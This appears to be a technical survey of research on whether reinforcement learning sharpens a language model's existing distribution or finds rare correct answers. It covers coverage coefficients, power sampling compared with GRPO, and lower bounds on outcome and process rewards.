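Software can compute the probability of a finished text in a single pass through the network, but finding the most probable text is much harder. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts. Huang and colleagues show that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

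Greedy decoding, a shortcut that takes the most probable token at every step, can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model writes the two-token texts "ab", "ba" and "bb" with probabilities 40%, 30% and 30%. Greedy decoding starts with "b", because texts that begin with "b" have a total probability of 60%. It then produces "ba" or "bb", each with probability 30%, and misses "ab".

Huang and colleagues call any score that comes from the model alone a self-reward. The score could be the model's verdict when asked to judge an answer, or how often the same final answer turns up among its samples. Their theory uses the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole text:

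r_self(x, y) = log p0(y | x)

Let y*(x) be the text with the highest self-reward under the base model for prompt x. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, for instance, it must produce y*(x) at least 60% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. In practice, a probability above 50% is enough, because each of its tokens, given those before it, must then also have a probability above 50%, so greedy decoding will find y*(x).

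This definition does not include correctness. Sharpening improves a model only if the model's most probable answers tend to be right, which is an empirical question.

### The coverage coefficient

If the base model produces y*(x) with probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to see it once. The coverage coefficient is the average of this number over prompts:

C = E_x[1 / p0(y*(x) | x)]

A few bad prompts can dominate the average. If the best answer has probability 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.0001 on the other half, C is 5,005.

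Huang and colleagues suggest that C may be small for real models, because several studies found that a moderate number of samples usually includes a good answer. In their own tests, 50 samples almost always included a correct one. But these results reflect the total probability of all correct answers, and C depends on the probability of one particular text, which can be far lower. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) sampled several solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at low temperature and kept the most probable. The kept solutions had an average negative log-probability of about 0.036 nats per token. A 600-token solution with that average has a probability of about 4 × 10^-10, so it would take over two billion ordinary samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their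 results that accept any answer whose log-probability is close to the maximum, which requires much less coverage.

### Fine-tuning on the best of N samples

The first algorithm draws N answers from the base model for each of n prompts. For each prompt, it keeps the answer with the highest probability under the base model, then fine-tunes the model on the n kept answers. The fine-tuned model should then produce in one attempt the kind of answer that previously took N attempts and a comparison of their probabilities.

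This can go wrong in two ways. The best answer may not appear among the N samples, or the network may not learn the right lesson from n examples. If N is N* × log(2/δ), the share of prompts on which the trained model falls short is, up to a constant factor, at most

log(|Π|/ρ) / (δn) + C/N*

Here |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, and ρ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. To bring the sum below ε, n must be proportional to 1/ε and N* to C/ε. The total number of samples is therefore proportional to

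C × log(|Π|/ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δε²)

If coverage is 100 times worse, the algorithm needs 100 times as many samples.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for algorithms that learn about the base model only by drawing answers and reading off their probabilities. For some classes of models, any such algorithm needs at least C × log|Π| / ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N fine-tuning is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. A variant that varies N by prompt improves on the bound for fixed N, because the number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

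So even when the model contains all the information, the number of samples needed to extract it grows at least in proportion to how rare the best answer is.

### How exploration can avoid the cost

The second algorithm uses reinforcement learning, with the self-reward in place of a checker and a KL penalty. Its simplest version needs only two answers per prompt, but the total number of answers it needs still grows with a measure of coverage that is at least as large as C. It also needs a margin between the best answer and the runner-up. If the two are almost equally probable, their rewards are almost equal, and training has to be extremely precise to prefer the best one.

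A more elaborate version, based on an algorithm called XPO, adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers. The number of samples it needs depends on the sequential extrapolation coefficient instead of C. This coefficient roughly measures how long a learner that has already seen many answers can keep finding new ones that it predicts poorly.

Linear softmax models show why this helps. In these models, the score of a complete text is a weighted sum of d known features:

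p(y | x) ∝ exp(θ_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y))

The difference between two texts' log-probabilities depends only on the d weights. If d is 100, a few hundred well-chosen texts may be enough to work out the weights, which then determine the score of every other text, including texts too rare to sample. For such models, the amount of exploration needed grows only polynomially with d, while C can grow exponentially.

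Huang and colleagues call this example stylised. Anyone who knew the weights could sharpen the model without training by multiplying them all by a constant. The theorem also counts samples, not computing time, and assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every step. Nobody has shown that large language models have such a convenient structure over whole texts. Still, the result rules out a simple argument against learning rare outputs. A text with probability 10^-30 is out of reach for a method that has to sample it first, but a method that can extrapolate from other texts might reach it.

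### Sharpening real models

Huang and colleagues first tested whether answers with high self-reward tend to be correct. They drew 50 answers per question from seven models, on six tasks ranging from grade-school math to college physics, and picked the answer with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, though every model did better than greedy decoding on at least one task. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases more samples made the results worse, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most probable answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

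They then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers:

| Model | Task | Lift in accuracy over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logical deduction) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations for which selection had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint of each run. But Tomihari and Sato found a similar effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own high-probability solutions to 500 problems, without using the correct answers, and its accuracy on MATH500 under ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%.

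### Sharpening never changes the order of outputs

With log-probability as the reward, the general formula for the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

q*(y | x) ∝ p0(y | x) × exp(log p0(y | x) / β) = p0(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Researchers call this the power distribution and write α for the exponent 1 + 1/β. Unlike the general formula, it has only one adjustable number, so once α is fixed, the base model determines the probability of every output.

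Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1/3, the exponent is 4, and the powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing by their sum gives about 87%, 11% and 2%. If the first answer is correct, the model's success rate rises from 50% to 87%. If the third is correct, its success rate falls from 20% to 2%, and its chance of solving the problem within ten attempts falls from 89% to 20%. No value of α above 1 helps in that case, because raising the probabilities to the same positive power doesn't change their order.

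Pure sharpening is easy to refute. If text a is more probable than text b under the base model but less probable after training, then raising the base distribution to a positive power cannot produce the trained model. The test needs no sampling, since software can compute all four probabilities exactly. Training never reaches its optimum exactly, so a tiny reversal between texts with nearly equal probabilities means little, but a large one is evidence against pure sharpening.

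A reversal would not refute every selection account, since reweighting by a checker's reward can also cause a reversal. But then the preference for the correct answer comes from the checker, not the base model.

Whether sharpening raises accuracy depends on how correctness is related to probability under the base model. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α increases, the success rate changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log p0. When answers are either right or wrong, success therefore rises as long as the correct texts have a higher average log-probability than the incorrect ones. As a control, they applied the same procedure to a network with random weights. The average log-probability it assigned to its own outputs rose from −13.4 to −12.4 nats per token, but its accuracy stayed at zero. Some reweighting of a random network's outputs would in theory make it a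 perfect prover, but sharpening can't produce that reweighting. A gain from sharpening is therefore evidence that the model had already learned something in pretraining about which answers are right.

### Testing the order in trained models

The prediction applies to complete texts, not to final answers or single tokens. Sharpening alone can change a model's most common answer. Suppose one solution with probability 0.3 leads to answer A, and seven different solutions with probability 0.1 each lead to answer B. The base model answers B 70% of the time. Sharpening with an exponent of 4 raises A to 92%, because B's probability was spread over seven less probable texts.

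Sharpening over whole texts can also change the order of tokens. In the two-letter example, an exponent of 4 raises the chance of starting with "a" from 40% to 61%. *Sparse but Critical* found that at positions where a model's predictions changed strongly during RL, the trained model's first choice had been the base model's first choice only about 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature can't reorder tokens, so RL did more than that, but sharpening over whole texts could in principle have produced the same reversals.

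The test is cleaner if each output is a single item from a list. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) compares product recommendation models before and after RL. On one dataset, the entropy of the distribution fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats, as expected from sharpening. But among the products that users actually wanted, those that had ranked between 11th and 500th moved down nearly twice as often as up. Sharpening leaves every rank unchanged, so RL did more than sharpen here, and part of what it added was harmful. The paper's explanation for the drop in rank is that training samples a plausible product for many users and penalises it each time it is wrong, which lowers its score even for users who would want it.

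Results on mathematical proofs are more mixed. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO, using a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs. They ranked the attempts at each problem by their probability before training. Correct proofs that were already probable usually became more so, while the rarest correct proofs almost never did. The ideal reweighting would have raised the probability of every correct proof of a theorem by the same factor, but GRPO favoured the common ones, so its result looked more like sharpening than its objective implies. The trained model therefore did better than the original with up to 16 attempts but worse with several hundred.

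He and colleagues then cut the reward by up to a quarter for correct proofs that were already probable under the model. With this change and some adjustments to training, the algorithm raised the probability of rare correct proofs more often than that of common ones. The model solved 8,065 of 9,600 problems during one pass through them, compared with 7,860 under standard GRPO and 7,707 without training. How closely RL resembles sharpening therefore depends on details of the algorithm that developers can change.

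### Power sampling

If RL only sharpens the base model, sampling directly from the power distribution should work as well as RL. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this without training the models and without using a checker or any correct answers during sampling.

Nobody can sample from the power distribution exactly, because normalising it requires a sum over all possible texts. Low temperature isn't a substitute, because it raises each token's probability to a power without regard to what follows. In the two-letter example, a temperature of 1/4 makes the model start with "a" 16% of the time, compared with 61% under the power distribution. The power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations over tokens that lead to many less probable ones. This could help in reasoning, where a step that looks likely may leave no good way to continue.

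Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution that we can compute only up to a constant. It works on a draft:

1. Pick a random position in the draft and have the model rewrite everything from there on.
2. Compute the ratio of the new draft's probability to the old one's under the base model, and raise it to the power α.
3. Multiply by a correction for how readily the rewriting step turns each draft into the other.
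4. Accept the new draft with a probability equal to the result, or always if the result is above 1.

If the rewriting continues long enough, the drafts follow the power distribution. To save time, the researchers built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewriting steps per block. They used α = 4, which had worked best. On MATH500 the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

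They compared it with GRPO on three models. The GRPO versions trained on MATH problems, so MATH500 resembles their training data, while HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) do not. All figures are percentages of questions solved with one final answer each.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
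| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain for the first model and 86% for the second. Sampling at low temperature achieved 67% and 54%, so much of the gain was possible without RL or power sampling. The comparison for Phi-3.5-mini is weak because GRPO barely improved that model on the problems it was trained for and made it worse at programming.

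Power sampling also kept more variety than the GRPO model did. With several attempts per question, it solved more MATH500 problems, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

### What equal scores can and can't prove

These results show that accuracy on MATH500 can rise from 50% to 75% without outside information, apart from the choice of α. A gain of that size therefore doesn't prove that RL taught a model new mathematics, because the base model can achieve it without RL.

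Matching scores don't show that RL works by sharpening, because two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems, or by solving the same problems in different ways. Karan and Du found that GRPO's answers were even more concentrated than those of power sampling in the region where the base model assigns the highest probability. This fits sharpening, but an average probability doesn't show whether training kept individual texts in the same order of probability.

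Power sampling may also fail to sample from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the original method behaves like a hill climber, accepting a new draft mainly when it is more probable and then getting stuck. A faster variant keeps 64 drafts in parallel, but by the end of one run these shared only six distinct beginnings. They replaced this variant with a simple rule that, every 64 tokens, keeps the most probable unfinished drafts and copies them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the rule scored 70.0% and the faster variant 70.6%.

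Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely. This gave the best results of any method they tried on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, with 78.4% on MATH500 against 75.4% for low temperature. On Phi-3.5-mini, the fine-tuning did worse than the faster sampler. It failed completely on the Qwen base model because the model learned to write extremely short answers.

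The objective causes this failure. Every additional token lowers a text's probability, so the most probable text is often short. Suppose a model stops without writing anything once in a million times. That empty answer is about 2,400 times as probable as a 600-token solution that averages 0.036 nats per token. Sharpening with an exponent of 4 raises this ratio to more than 10^13. The samplers of Karan and Du and others avoid the problem only because they never get close to their target distribution.

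### Replications on easy and hard problems

Other groups have reproduced the gains on MATH500. Tomihari and Sato used Karan and Du's method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured a rise from 50.8% to 71.4%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.8% with the same model by rewriting mainly where the model was uncertain, which also made the method up to 12.6 times faster.

On harder problems the method has mostly failed. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used the same RL procedure with two rewards, correctness and the base model's log-probability. On MATH500, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 66.9% with the correctness reward. With the log-probability reward it peaked at 63.5%, then collapsed to 19.6% as its answers became shorter. The reward kept rising throughout, so the objective was at fault, not the optimiser. When the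 researchers changed the objective to remove the advantage of short answers, the final score was 60.0%.

Mittal and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME and HMMT, two difficult mathematics competitions. Power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on these problems, while RL with the correctness reward consistently improved the model. We would expect this from the covariance result if the model's most probable solutions to hard problems are usually wrong.

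Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained three base models with GRPO and measured how much of the gain power sampling could recover. On MATH500 it recovered between 18% and 27%, far less than in Karan and Du's experiments. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to sampling at temperature 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. If we measure Karan and Du's gains relative to their low-temperature scores, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the remaining gap for the two Qwen models. That is still much more than 27%, so other differences, such as the models and the problems used for training, must also matter.

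Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from power sampling on AIME. With their 8-billion-parameter model, power sampling scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems and 20.4% on the 2025 problems, compared with 20.0% and 23.3% for greedy decoding and 26.7% and 26.3% for RL. With power sampling, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled. A better sampler might avoid some of these failures, so the results don't prove that correct solutions ranked too low for sharpening to help.

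Their other experiments give a clearer idea of what was missing. As in *Sparse but Critical*, they replaced some of the base model's tokens with the RL model's. On 120 AIME problems, RL had raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Replacing tokens wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of that gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. When the researchers also had the base model use its own first choice at the positions of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when it used the RL model's choices. Most of the gain therefore came from tokens that the base model ranked below its first choice. Sharpening over whole texts could have promoted such tokens if they led to more probable solutions, but the power sampler,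 which favors those solutions, did not reproduce the gain.

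## How costly it is to find a rare correct answer

Reinforcement learning with a checker can promote an answer that the base model ranks below its mistakes, which sharpening can't do. But the checker can only reward answers the model produces. If the model never produces a correct answer during training, it makes no practical difference whether that answer had a probability of 10^-30 or zero.

### The wait for a first success

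If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. For p = 10^-30, a system that wrote and checked a billion answers per second would need about 30 trillion years, over 2,000 times the age of the universe.

The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the network's weights, fades in the same way. For a 0/1 reward, the gradient of the success probability s is

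∇s = s × (average of ∇ log p(y | x) over correct outputs y)

The softmax keeps s above zero, so the exact gradient need not be zero, but it shrinks in proportion to s. Training estimates this gradient from samples, and if none of them is correct, the reward provides no information for the estimate. According to *MInTRL* (2026), training with a finite number of samples behaves as if the rewards for unseen answers did not exist.

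*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the base model, so every group of answers contained only failures and produced no gradient. The book recommends choosing an easier task, using a curriculum, and checking before training that some groups contain both successes and failures.

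A yes/no reward also carries little information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the standard formula for the average number of bits per attempt:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Checking whether an answer is correct, when it has probability p of being correct, gives the most information on average at p = 1/2, where it gives 1 bit. The average is 0.54 bits at p = 1/8, about 0.00002 bits at 10^-6 and about 10^-28 bits at 10^-30. Singling out one text among 10^30 equally likely ones takes about 100 bits. A hundred yes/no questions would be enough if each one halved the possibilities, but a checker of finished answers can only test one text at a time, and almost every text fails.

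Each bit takes more tokens to obtain on long tasks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, may have needed about a million output tokens for tasks it solved half the time. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million tokens. Such figures don't by themselves establish that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already in the base model, an inference that *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes people have drawn from them. A few thousand attempts at questions the model answers correctly about half the time provide far more than the 100 bits needed to single out a text with probability 10^-30. The difficulty is finding such questions.

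### A model simple enough for proofs

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the cost of learning depends on the base model, for a simplified kind of language model. Each prompt x has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long, and each token is one of k possibilities. The model writes one token at a time, with probabilities

p_w(v | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1)) ∝ exp(w · φ(x, y_1, …, y_(i−1), v))

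Each score is a weighted sum of known features φ, with weights w. The linear softmax models of sharpening theory have the same form, but they score complete texts, while the model here scores single tokens. Training changes w but not φ, much like training only the last layer of a network.

The main assumption is that some weight vector w* of length 1 gives the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token, at every position of every correct response. This only has to hold when the preceding tokens are correct. Since the features have length at most 1, the margin γ measures how clearly they separate right tokens from wrong ones. Multiplying w* by a large enough number makes every correct token almost certain, so the task has a solution. The remaining question is how many answers the learner must check to find it.

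The learner uses a basic policy gradient method related to GRPO. It samples a response and checks it. If the response is correct, the learner adjusts w to make it more likely; otherwise, it leaves w unchanged. Each update is therefore the same as a supervised training step on the correct response, except that the learner has to find that response by sampling.

### Why the cost grows as 1/α

When the model is given correct responses, it needs about 1/(γ²ε) examples to bring its error rate down to ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors here and below. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, each usable example takes about 1/α draws, so the simplest version of the algorithm needs about 1/(αγ²ε) draws.

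A better version tries the current model first and searches with the base model only if that attempt fails. A learner that sees the correct response after each mistake makes only about 1/γ² mistakes in all, so it needs only about that many searches, at 1/α draws each. The prompts it already gets right cost one check each. The total number of checks is about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

With γ = 0.1 and a target error of 1%, this is 110,000 checks if α is 0.001, and about 10^32 if α is 10^-30.

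### The base-model barrier

In practice α varies from prompt to prompt. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the likelihood quantile at ε, which is roughly the probability that the base model gives the correct response on all but the worst fraction ε of prompts. Suppose that this probability is 0.1 on 90% of prompts, 0.001 on another 8% and 10^-30 on the last 2%:

| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Draws per search |
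|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10^-30 | 10^30 |

The learner doesn't have to solve the worst prompts until its target error requires it. In this example, training brings the error down to about 2% and then stalls, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the base-model barrier. The coverage coefficient for self-training, an average over all prompts, would already be about 2 × 10^28.

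If the learner makes half its guesses uniformly at random, a search never takes much more than k^N draws. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general. For any learner that can consult the base model and check finished responses, there is a task with margin γ where the number of checks required is about 1/γ² divided by the likelihood quantile. If the base model is no better than random guessing on the hard prompts, that number is k^N/γ². The learner is like someone trying to open a combination lock with N dials and k positions on each, where a failed attempt gives no hint about which dials were wrong.

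Better pretraining doesn't remove the barrier in the worst case. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining method can produce a model that is no better than random guessing on a fraction ε of prompts. With many more examples, ordinary training already brings the error down to ε. Outcome rewards can then improve the model very little, because it either already solves a prompt or has almost no chance of finding the correct answer.

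For real base models, many questions fall between these extremes. In the sampling experiments, the models solved such questions once in tens, hundreds or thousands of attempts. On these questions, 1/α is small enough for sampling to be practical, and outcome-reward RL can turn rare successes into reliable ones.

### Checking every token

Now suppose the learner gets a process reward, meaning that the checker reports after every token whether the response so far is correct. As in the earlier example of a 20-step solution, the learner can retry each token until it is right, so random guessing takes about Nk draws instead of k^N. For k = 10 and N = 30, that is 300 instead of 10^30, leaving out 1/γ² and other factors that the two counts share.

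A good base model reduces the number of draws further. If it gives each correct token a probability of one half, the complete response has a probability of about 10^-9. Finding it takes about a billion draws with outcome rewards and 60 with process rewards. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore replace the likelihood quantile with a token-level version, based on the least probable token in each correct response. Even for random guessing, the token-level quantile is 1/k, regardless of the response's length.

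The learner in this proof also returns to the same partial response and tries the next token again. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates how much that ability contributes. In its example, a model mildly prefers the right token at each step of one hidden path, but after any wrong step it picks tokens uniformly at random and gives no further guidance. Suppose there are ten possible tokens and 30 steps, and the model gives the right token a probability of one half at each step. A learner that must start every sample from the beginning then needs at least about 180 million samples to discover the last step reliably. This holds even if it sees the full next-token probabilities at every position it visits, because it still has to reach the last position by chance.

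If the learner can return to a partial text, it can sample the next token about 100 times, keep the most common one and move on. By Rege's theorem, about 3,100 samples are then enough to find the whole path with 99% confidence. No checker is needed in this example, because the correct token is the base model's most probable one at each step, even though the path as a whole is improbable. Needing a large number of samples to get a complete correct answer therefore doesn't show that the base model lacks the information.

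### Measurements on synthetic data and Qwen3-8B

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the barrier on an artificial task with 128-token responses, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 32 kinds of prompt. After supervised training, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^-12 on four of the 32 kinds. They then ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient training with 1,024 fresh prompts per step. With outcome rewards, the probability of a correct response on those four kinds stayed near zero, and the overall error levelled off. With process rewards, that probability rose and the overall error kept falling.

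The 1/p argument predicts the failure with outcome rewards. Each kind of prompt came up about 128,000 times, so at a probability of 10^-12 the expected number of successes was about 10^-7. The model also had little opportunity to learn the hard prompts indirectly from the easy ones, because the kinds of prompt were nearly orthogonal vectors and shared mainly a rule about which token tends to follow which.

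They also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B, its post-trained version, on the 500 problems of MATH-500, drawing 64 answers per problem. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but both estimates were zero for small enough ε. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu take this as a sign that post-training did not help the model solve problems on which the base model had no success.

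This is weak evidence for a barrier. As in the tool-use experiment, a model that fails 64 times could still have a success probability of over 4%. The quantiles also show only what fraction of problems each model failed, not which ones, so the post-trained model could have solved some problems that the base model never did. And the sampler discarded improbable tokens, which may have made some correct answers impossible to sample.

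### Saving on checks doesn't save on sampling

Sharpening theory suggested that a method that extrapolates from other texts might reach a rare text without first sampling it, and so avoid needing about 1/p samples. One such method, XPO, needs few rewards, but Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that in the worst case it can't also save computation. They separately count the answers the learner has checked and the answers it draws from a model. The learner finds out an answer's features only when a model produces that answer.

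They measure coverage by the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the KL-penalised optimum and its probability under the base model. If the optimum almost always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, the ratio is about a million. They prove that any learner must either check at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a very large number of samples. With enough features, that number is at least about the smaller of the coverage ratio and e^(1/(2β)), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

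The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. The reward depends on d unknown weights, so in principle the learner could work out the answer from a modest number of rewards. But even if the learner can sample from a model with any weights, it rarely samples the hidden answer unless those weights point in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can either search through possible weights, which takes a number of samples exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the answer appears. With a million features, β = 0.01 and a hidden answer of probability 10^-30, the bound is around 5 × 10^21 samples.

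However, the number of checks need not depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many answers from the base model but sends the checker only answers whose features differ enough from the ones already checked. This helps when checking is slow, as when a person has to read a proof. But the number of samples still depends on coverage, so finding an answer of probability 10^-30 remains impractical.

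Exploring one token at a time can help here too. If the optimum gives each token at most twice its base probability, a 100-token answer can still be 2^100, or about 10^30, times more probable under the optimum than under the base model. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose compute depends on the factor of 2 per token instead of the factor of 10^30. It needs rewards only for finished answers, so process rewards are not the only way past the barrier. But it must be able to return to partial answers, and the optimum must have the same simple linear form at every token.

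### Why pretraining usually supplies coverage

If good answers were usually this rare, outcome-reward RL would hardly ever work. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* why next-token prediction tends to make good answers common enough. Their coverage profile at N is the share of responses, drawn from the distribution behind the training data, to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability under that distribution. They prove that a small share is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work.

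Average loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can make coverage look much worse than it is. The KL divergence between the data distribution and the model over whole texts can grow in proportion to their length. Using only this divergence, Chen and colleagues get a figure of about exp(KL/ε) samples for an error of ε. With a divergence of 50 nats and a 10% error, that is e^500 samples. But when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew with length while the coverage profile did not.

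KL divergence is an average, so a few badly covered texts can dominate it. Suppose a word occurs in one text in 1,000 and happens to be missing from a training set of 500 texts. A model that matches the training set exactly gives the word zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the model still covers the other 99.9% of texts. A model that failed on a large share of texts could not have the lowest training loss, because each text it makes N times too rare adds log N to its loss compared with the true distribution.

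This guarantee has two limits. First, it helps only if the training data contains good answers to the kind of question at hand. If 10% of the relevant responses in the data are correct, a model that covers the data well will also produce correct ones fairly often, but if none are, good coverage doesn't help. Second, the guarantee bounds how many texts a model covers badly, but not how badly it covers them. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the base-model barrier. Even if pretraining leaves only a small fraction of prompts uncovered, correct answers to those prompts can still be as rare as under random guessing.

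### How far the proofs apply to real models

The lower bounds are worst-case results. They show that for every learner some task is this hard, but they don't show that typical mathematics problems are. In a worst-case task, the answers to easy prompts can be useless for hard ones, whereas real problems share definitions, methods and intermediate steps. We therefore can't infer from a low α on one problem how hard it will be to find a correct answer in a training run that includes related problems.

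The positive results depend on the assumption of frozen features much more than the lower bound on outcome rewards does. The bound covers any learner that uses the base model's probabilities and the checker, so retraining the features would not avoid it on the worst-case tasks. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning deep networks resembles training with frozen features, but they say extending their algorithms to more general models is perhaps the most important open question.

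The assumption of one correct response per prompt has the largest effect on the numbers. For real models, α should be the success probability, which can be 0.001 even if each correct text has a probability of only 10^-30. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that when only the final answer counts, good coverage of final answers is enough, and this can be much easier to achieve than good coverage of whole texts.

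Process rewards are also more complicated when many responses are correct. In the simplified setting, a partial response either matches the single correct one or is already wrong. In ordinary writing, a model can abandon a mistake and start again, so almost any beginning could still lead to a correct answer. A useful checker therefore has to judge whether a step makes success more likely, which is much harder than checking for a match. The comparison between k^N and Nk assumes that this judgement is always right.

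### What has to happen before the first success

Suppose a base model's total probability of answering a problem correctly, over all wordings, was 10^-30, and training raised it to 90%. A billion independent answers from the base model would have had a 10^-21 chance of including even one correct answer. If the method learns only from sampled successes, rewarding the base model's own answers to that problem can't explain the improvement. Something else must have raised the probability before the first success.

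Easier prompts can provide early correct answers for training to reinforce. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a small Transformer that sees two chains of linked points and must name the end of the chain containing a given starting point. The reward depends only on the final answer. The paper proves that if enough training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow links one by one and can then solve longer examples too. If such examples are too rare, its behaviour stays almost unchanged even after exponentially long training. The reward is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether training includes enough of the easier examples.

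Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a similar effect in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four RL methods never earned a reward when the task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten points each. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five points instead, ordinary outcome-reward RL learned to solve the large graphs too. A model trained only on the smaller graphs, and so never rewarded on a large one, solved about 65% of the large graphs.

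Rewards for intermediate steps can also raise the probability, but only if they contain information that the final reward lacks. VinePPO, one of the four methods that failed, scores each step by sampling completions from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. If every completion fails, every step gets the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried scoring steps with stronger models that could solve the task 65% or 85% of the time. The steps then got different scores, but training still failed, and the model often ended up repeating characters or words. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, giving partial credit for each test a program passed got training started. The rate of fully correct programs stayed below 1% during this phase, but that was enough for training with a reward for full success to raise it to nearly 100%.

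Supervised training on demonstrations raises a correct answer's probability directly, because the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself first. Sometimes a few demonstrations are enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher's guidance on a small number of problems that are slightly too hard for the model, then uses RL for the rest once some attempts succeed.

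Hints work by replacing some of the model's choices. If a correct answer depends on ten tokens that the model would pick with probability 0.001 each, supplying those ten makes the answer 10^30 times more likely. *MInTRL* corrects only a few tokens per answer for this reason, and warns that a model may not learn reliably from answers too different from what it would have written.

Training on failures can also help, by making the sampled mistakes less likely. But if the freed probability spreads over all other texts in proportion to their existing probabilities, a text with probability 10^-30 gains almost nothing. Training on failures would help much only if the network generalised from them.

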